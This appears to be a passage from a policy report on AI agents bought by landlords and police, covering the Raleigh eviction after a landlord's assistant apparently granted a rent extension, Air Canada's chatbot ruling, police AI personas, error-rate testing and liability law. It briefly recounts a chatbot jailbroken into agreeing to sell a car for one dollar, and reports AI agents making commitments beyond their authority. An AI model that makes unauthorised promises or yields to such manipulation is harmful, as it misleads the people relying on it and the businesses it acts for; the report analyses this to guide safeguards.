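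The commission also approved a free three-month pilot of Axon cameras on streetlights, which did not need the city council's consent. The council voted 10–4 to take up the matter anyway, which delayed the pilot. On 27 October its attempt to veto the pilot failed 9–6, one vote short of the ten needed, according to Rainey (2026), in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*.

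The ACLU counted more than 55 localities that ended Flock contracts in a year over federal access to the data (Curl, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, 2026). In November San Diego's council withdrew its police department's authorisation to use Flock, though the cameras remained in place (KPBS, *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*, 2026). The council acted through a yearly review that lets it cancel or change its approval of surveillance technology. Such a review gives critics a regular chance to stop a product, even if nobody caught the problem before the purchase.

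### Have the rules changed what governments buy?

More than 300 public bodies have used the coalition's FactSheet, and Washington, DC, includes a version in its handbook. Nobody appears to have counted the purchases that agencies rejected or changed because of a FactSheet. The 2023 contract dataset can't provide that count, because the coalition published its first templates in March 2024. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's new law can't have stopped a sale yet.

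The clearest changes came where somebody had the power to refuse. An IT director in the seven-city study rejected a product because her council had made AI reviews compulsory. California's law on AI-written police reports forced Axon to keep the first drafts or stop supplying Draft One there. Los Angeles and San Diego acted against Flock over privacy. These objections concerned secrecy, data sharing or missing records. No government is known to have turned down a product because it missed an error limit in one of the coalition's templates.

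Researchers could measure the templates' effect without much expense, because government contracts are usually public records. They could count how many contracts include an acceptance test, an audit right and an indemnity outside the liability cap, comparing those that coalition members signed before and after March 2024 with those of similar agencies that never joined. They would also need to ask each agency whether it ever ran the test.

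## AI agents sold to landlords and police

An AI agent takes steps itself, such as sending messages or making commitments, without a person approving each one. A tenant score or a draft police report leaves the next step to a person. Landlords now use AI assistants to write to tenants about rent and repairs, and at least one company sells police forces AI personas that chat with suspects online. In November 2026 a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, lost her home eleven days before the date by which her landlord's AI assistant had apparently agreed she could pay her overdue rent.

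### The emails in Raleigh

Sarnowski (2026), in *Was a Raleigh tenant evicted*, describes the case of Laura Mack, a tenant at Colony Townhome Apartments who owed $3,934.17. On 8 November she received an email, signed with the complex's name, asking when she wanted to pay. She answered that she would pay at the end of the month. The reply said, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." An eviction notice arrived on 16 November, and she had to leave on the 19th.

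The local broadcaster WRAL broke the story and has seen the emails, so their wording is well documented, but it is less certain who or what wrote them. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) relays WRAL's account, in which a leasing agent allegedly told Mack that the complex's AI assistant, Olivia, had granted the extension by mistake. Colony had told residents in December 2025 that Olivia could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Olivia's messages normally carry an AI label, but these emails had none. One mentioned a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling, so she assumed that someone in the office had written it.

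Colony had not publicly confirmed the leasing agent's explanation in the days after the eviction, according to a Substack summary, *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026). In a reply to WRAL on 24 November, Colony's spokesperson, Alfred Leach, said that Mack had already had notice that she would have to leave, and that agreeing a payment date would not change the "court-ordered lockout", according to *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* (Miraflor, 2026).

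That reply fits how evictions work in North Carolina. Crenshaw's *As the Summary Ejectment Case Turns* explains that a landlord can evict a residential tenant only through the courts. According to the City of Raleigh's *Evictions and Foreclosures*, a magistrate hears both sides, and either side then has ten days to appeal. If the tenant loses and does not appeal, the sheriff sends a letter with the date by which the tenant must move.

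If the 16 November notice was the sheriff's letter, the magistrate had probably ruled by 6 November, two days before the first email. In that case, Colony's assistant was arranging a payment date with a tenant Colony was already evicting. If the ruling came less than ten days before that email, Mack could still have appealed when the email arrived, but its apparent offer of more time gave her a reason not to.

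Mack tried to challenge the eviction but lost the apartment, according to Bored Panda's *Woman Gets Evicted Despite Having Written Confirmation Of Rent Extension*. She moved to a hotel and asked a court to reverse the eviction. On 2 December, *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) still described her as fighting it, and no ruling in her favour is publicly known.

### Whether an assistant's promise binds the landlord

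American law has long dealt with employees who promise more than their employers allow. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has told them they may do, and apparent authority when the employer's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee may act for the business. If a shop puts someone behind the till, a customer can rely on the price that person charges, even if the manager has privately forbidden discounts.

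The doctrine does not fit software exactly, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of its user, not as a legal agent. That does not necessarily help the landlord, because a message the landlord sends with a tool is still the landlord's own. North Carolina has also adopted a model law on electronic transactions, under which a person and an automated system can form a contract even if no employee reviewed what the system did.

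A business can still get out of a deal that was an obvious mistake. In December 2023 a user told the chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website to agree with anything the customer said, then got it to agree to sell a car for one dollar. A court would probably not enforce that deal, because the user knew the dealer had not meant it. But landlords often give tenants a few extra weeks to pay rent, so a tenant who is offered that has no reason to think it is a mistake.

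Mack therefore has a good argument that she could treat the emails as Colony's. Colony had told residents to take rent questions to Olivia, and the emails carried Colony's name and asked Mack to choose a date. She would have the same argument if an employee had typed them.

Mack faces other difficulties, though. A landlord's promise to wait for money a tenant already owes is often not binding unless the tenant gives something in return. A court can sometimes enforce the promise anyway if the tenant reasonably relied on it and lost out, a principle called estoppel. The email also accepted a payment date without saying that the eviction was off. Mack told WRAL she understood it to mean that she had until 30 November to pay or find somewhere else. If a magistrate had already ruled against her, she would need a court to set aside or delay the order, since the leasing office could not cancel it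 by email.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake comes from Canada and rests on a different principle. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

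In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. Moffatt only had to prove that he had reasonably relied on a careless statement and lost money, not that the chatbot could bind the airline to a contract.

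The decision does not bind other courts in Canada or any in North Carolina. A similar claim could still suit Mack better than a claim that Colony had agreed to a new deadline, but she would have to show what she lost because of the email. If the sheriff would have locked her out on 19 November anyway, her loss might be limited to what she would have saved by appealing or starting to look for a new home on 8 November.

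North Carolina's legislators have focused on disclosure. State senator Jim Burgin has tried for three years to pass a "Bot Bill" that would require businesses to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but it has not advanced. A label might have prompted Mack to call the office, but it would not have settled whether she could rely on the AI's answer. Burgin told WRAL that notification and liability are separate issues.

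Other tenants are likely to meet the same problem. In *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, Bisaha (2026) reported for the US public broadcaster NPR in September that landlords were using chatbots to deal with tenants, and interviewed a renter who just wanted help from a human.

### Massive Blue's undercover personas

A tenant who gets a wrong email can show it to a reporter, but people who chat with an undercover police persona may never learn that software wrote the messages. Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police a product called Overwatch, marketed as an "AI-powered force multiplier for public safety". Overwatch creates fictional personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. 404 Media, a technology news site, obtained a company presentation through a public records request and published its findings jointly with Wired in April 2025.

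The presentation listed border security, school safety and human trafficking among the uses. According to Liberty Nation, an opinion site that quotes the Wired article, the personas included a 14-year-old boy for child trafficking cases, an "AI pimp", a "college protestor" and a 25-year-old from Dearborn, Michigan, who speaks a Yemeni dialect of Arabic.

Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media and up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation, so each persona cost at least $7,200. The state's Department of Public Safety paid with a grant meant to prevent human trafficking. Because someone else was paying, the county had less reason to ask what it was getting, as did Sumner, Washington, when a grant paid for its first year of plate readers.

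By summer 2024 Overwatch had led to no known arrests, 404 Media found. Undercover work can take a long time, so this does not prove that the product fails, but it leaves the sales claims without public evidence. Criminal Legal News reports that Massive Blue would not say which departments used the product or how many arrests it had helped bring about. The founder said that disclosing "proprietary information" could jeopardise investigations and put victims in danger. That is a fair reason to hide the personas' names and photographs, but not to hide how many conversations they have held and how many of these led to a charge. Jason Koebler, one of the 404 Media reporters, asked Pinal County for its training materials and other records on the product, and the records site MuckRock lists that request as rejected (Koebler, in *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*).

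*AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (Here & Now, August 2026), a public radio segment, covered a company that offers digital AI personas to police departments across the United States. No arrest resulting from Overwatch has become public since the 2025 articles.

Police have made an arrest with a simpler method. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child*, reported in October that police had arrested a man who allegedly tried to meet a 15-year-old boy who did not exist. Police in Livonia, Michigan, had made the boy's photograph with AI, but an officer set up the account and wrote the messages as him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026). She can testify about why she wrote each one. The case shows that a generated photograph can help an investigation, but not that software could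 have handled the conversation.

American courts do not allow a conviction if the police induced a crime that the defendant was not already inclined to commit. In an ordinary sting, the defence can ask the officer who first suggested the crime, and why. With an AI persona, the defence would need the full record of messages and the vendor's instructions to the model to answer those questions. A model that tends to keep a conversation going might push harder than an officer would, and nobody would notice without reading the messages.

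If 50 personas each exchanged 200 messages a day, reading all 10,000 at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours, or more than three officers' full working days. Police ran fake accounts before they had AI to run them. The Marshall Project's *How AI-powered police forces watch your every move* reports that the Memphis police used a Facebook account for a fictional protester called "Bob Smith" to connect with local activists. Software makes such accounts cheaper to run, which makes it easier for police to run more of them than supervisors can follow.

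A police force could test the product before using it on the public. Officers could play traffickers, curious strangers and frightened victims, and count how often the persona suggested a crime first or failed to alert an officer when someone was in danger. The protester personas are harder to test, because attending a protest is not a crime and it is unclear what would count as a successful conversation.

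### What acting adds to validation

An agent's mistakes are harder to catch than those of a product that only advises. A landlord can overrule a tenant score before rejecting anyone, but if an agent sends a tenant an email with a mistake in it, the tenant may have acted on it before the landlord notices. Tests of an agent therefore have to measure both the accuracy of its answers and what it commits the buyer to.

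Small error rates can also affect many tenants. If a company manages 10,000 apartments and sends each tenant two messages a month, a 0.5% error rate means 100 of those 20,000 messages are wrong. Most of the errors might be harmless, such as the wrong opening hours for the gym, but if one in ten concerns money or moving out, ten households a month could make a serious decision based on false information.

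Few pilots are large enough to detect this. If an agent answers 60 test messages without an error, its failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 1,000 wrong messages a month. By the same 3/*n* rule, a landlord would need about 600 test messages without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher than 0.5%.

Longer tasks create another problem, because an agent may need to get every step right. Suppose an AI leasing agent takes 50 steps to fill an empty apartment, from writing the advertisement to preparing the lease, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the task without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). To raise this to 95%, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

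The calculation understates the share of perfect tasks for an agent that corrects its own errors. If the agent corrected half of them, the share would rise to about 78%. But some errors make every later step wrong too. An agent that misreads the rent at the start can write the advertisement, answer enquiries and prepare the lease well in every other respect, all with the wrong rent. A buyer who marked each step separately might count one mistake in 50 and be satisfied, so a pilot should count whole tasks that ended correctly.

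The product can also change after the buyer has tested it. Many vendors build their agents on another company's model, and can switch to a cheaper or newer one without changing anything the buyer sees. The buyer's test results then apply to a model that is no longer in use.

Suppose a leasing assistant handles 500 repair requests a month, and its original model wrongly marks 1% of them as finished. If the vendor switches to a model that wrongly marks 8%, false entries rise from five a month to 40. Unless the landlord repeats the test, it will learn of the change only from tenants' complaints.

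### What to ask before buying an agent

The due-diligence questions for other AI products apply to agents, but a buyer also needs to decide what the agent may do and who will watch for its mistakes.

| Requirement | A landlord's assistant | A police persona |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | It can look up a balance but can't accept a payment date. | It can't suggest a crime. |
| Approval for binding acts | Staff approve messages about payment dates, fees and moving out. | An officer approves contact with a named person and any plan to meet. |
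| Logs | The landlord keeps every message, the model version and the records it drew on. | Police keep the same records, and the defence can see them. |
| Disclosure | Each message tells the tenant that software wrote it and what it cannot agree to. | Prosecutors tell the court and the defence which messages software wrote. |
| Retesting | The landlord repeats the test after any change of model or instructions. | Police do the same before the new version contacts anyone. |

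Limits work best when the software enforces them. A vendor may instruct the model not to grant extensions, but the model can fail to follow the instruction, and a tenant may get it to make an exception, as the Chevrolet dealer's customer did. It is safer for the system to hold any message that contains a payment date until an employee releases it. The vendor's test should include people who try to get around the limit.

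A private limit on the assistant's authority does not protect the landlord in court, because apparent authority depends on what the tenant could see. The message has to state the limit, for example that only a named manager can change a payment date. But a general disclaimer should not excuse the landlord from every mistake. If tenants have to confirm everything with the office, the assistant saves nobody any time, and the Canadian tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check the chatbot's answers.

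Having an employee approve an AI agent's messages is practical if the employee checks only those that could seriously affect tenants. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 messages a month and 3% concern payment dates, fees or moving out. At two minutes each, an employee could check those 600 messages in 20 hours. Reading all 20,000 for 30 seconds each would take 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Employees may still approve messages without reading them carefully, just as officers may sign AI-drafted reports they have barely checked. The landlord can measure this by planting a few wrong messages each month and counting how many are approved.

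The landlord should also check the correspondence before taking a step that is hard to undo. "Before someone evicted that lady, they should have reviewed their documents," Burgin told WRAL. Reading a tenant's recent emails would take a few minutes per eviction and require no technical knowledge. In Raleigh, it would have revealed the promise, whether Olivia or an employee had made it.

Logs need to record which files the model could access and which it read, as well as the text the tenant received. If a reply was wrong, the landlord has to know whether the model ignored the tenant's file, read an out-of-date one or never had access to it. In Mack's case, Olivia may have been able to see her maintenance request but not the eviction case, which would explain the friendly and misleading email without any fault in the language model. Colony has not said what information Olivia had.

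Retesting costs much less than the first test if the buyer keeps the questions. A landlord could store 600 invented tenant emails with the correct answers and run them through each new version. Software can check whether a reply accepts a date or waives a fee, so an employee has to read only the doubtful ones. Under a notice-of-change clause, the vendor tells the landlord when a retest is due, but the contract should also require the vendor to keep the old version running until the new one has passed. The vendor may not be able to promise that for long, since developers eventually retire old models. In that case, the landlord needs a way to switch the agent off and return to ordinary email.

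Small landlords will not write 600 test emails, but they can ask the vendor to remove the agent's power to agree to anything, which leaves much less to test. An assistant that only reports balances, takes repair requests and passes everything else to a person can still give wrong information, but it has far fewer ways to make a promise the landlord will not keep.

### Who should pay for an agent's mistakes

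An assistant like Olivia may involve three companies: the developer that trained the language model, the vendor that built the leasing product and the landlord that uses it. A sensible rule would hold liable whichever company could most easily have prevented the mistake. In Raleigh that was probably the landlord, which could have read its own emails before the eviction. If a vendor switched to a model that makes far more mistakes, it would be the vendor, which could have tested the model first. If the same model makes false promises in thousands of leasing offices, it would be the developer, which can correct the model once for everyone.

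*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that has one Republican backer. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the draft immediately.

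A tenant like Mack is a third party because she signed no contract with the company that trained the model. Whether the draft would help her depends on details such as whether a mistaken email counts as an action against her. It could also depend on which models the law covers. The draft is one of a group of proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and a leasing assistant may run on a small, cheap model.

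Developers can object that they do not control how a landlord uses their model. A developer cannot know, for example, that a leasing office has failed to connect its assistant to the eviction records. If developers had to pay for every such mistake, they might raise prices for everyone or forbid customers to use the model for risky work such as housing and policing. Landlords might also take less care if someone else paid for their mistakes.

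These are good reasons not to make the developer solely liable, but weaker reasons to exempt it, because the affected person usually cannot tell which company caused the mistake. The tenant could sue the landlord, who could then recover a share from the vendor or developer. To do that, the landlord would need the logs and a contract without a very low liability cap.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to sue over defective software, but only for some harms. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, which would make it harder for a company to withhold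 everything as proprietary.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains responsible for a defect that an update introduces while the product is under its control, so a vendor could not avoid liability by arguing that the original version was safe. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim because someone else contributed to the harm. If a plate reader in Europe misread a number plate and police set a dog on the driver, as officers did to Brandon Upchurch in Toledo, the manufacturer could not reduce the driver's compensation by blaming the officers. The driver would still have to show that the misreading was a cause of the injury.

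The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover invasion of privacy, discrimination or financial loss on its own, so it leaves out most of the harms that AI agents and other products in this market are likely to cause. A European tenant in Mack's position could not use it to recover hotel bills. Pupils could not claim merely because a chatbot sent their records abroad, nor could an applicant merely because a biased tenant score kept them out of an apartment. A person wrongly accused after chatting with a police persona would have no claim under the directive unless the accusation caused one of the listed harms.

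In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over some of these other harms. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tenants and suspects in Europe therefore still depend on national law and EU privacy and discrimination rules for such claims.
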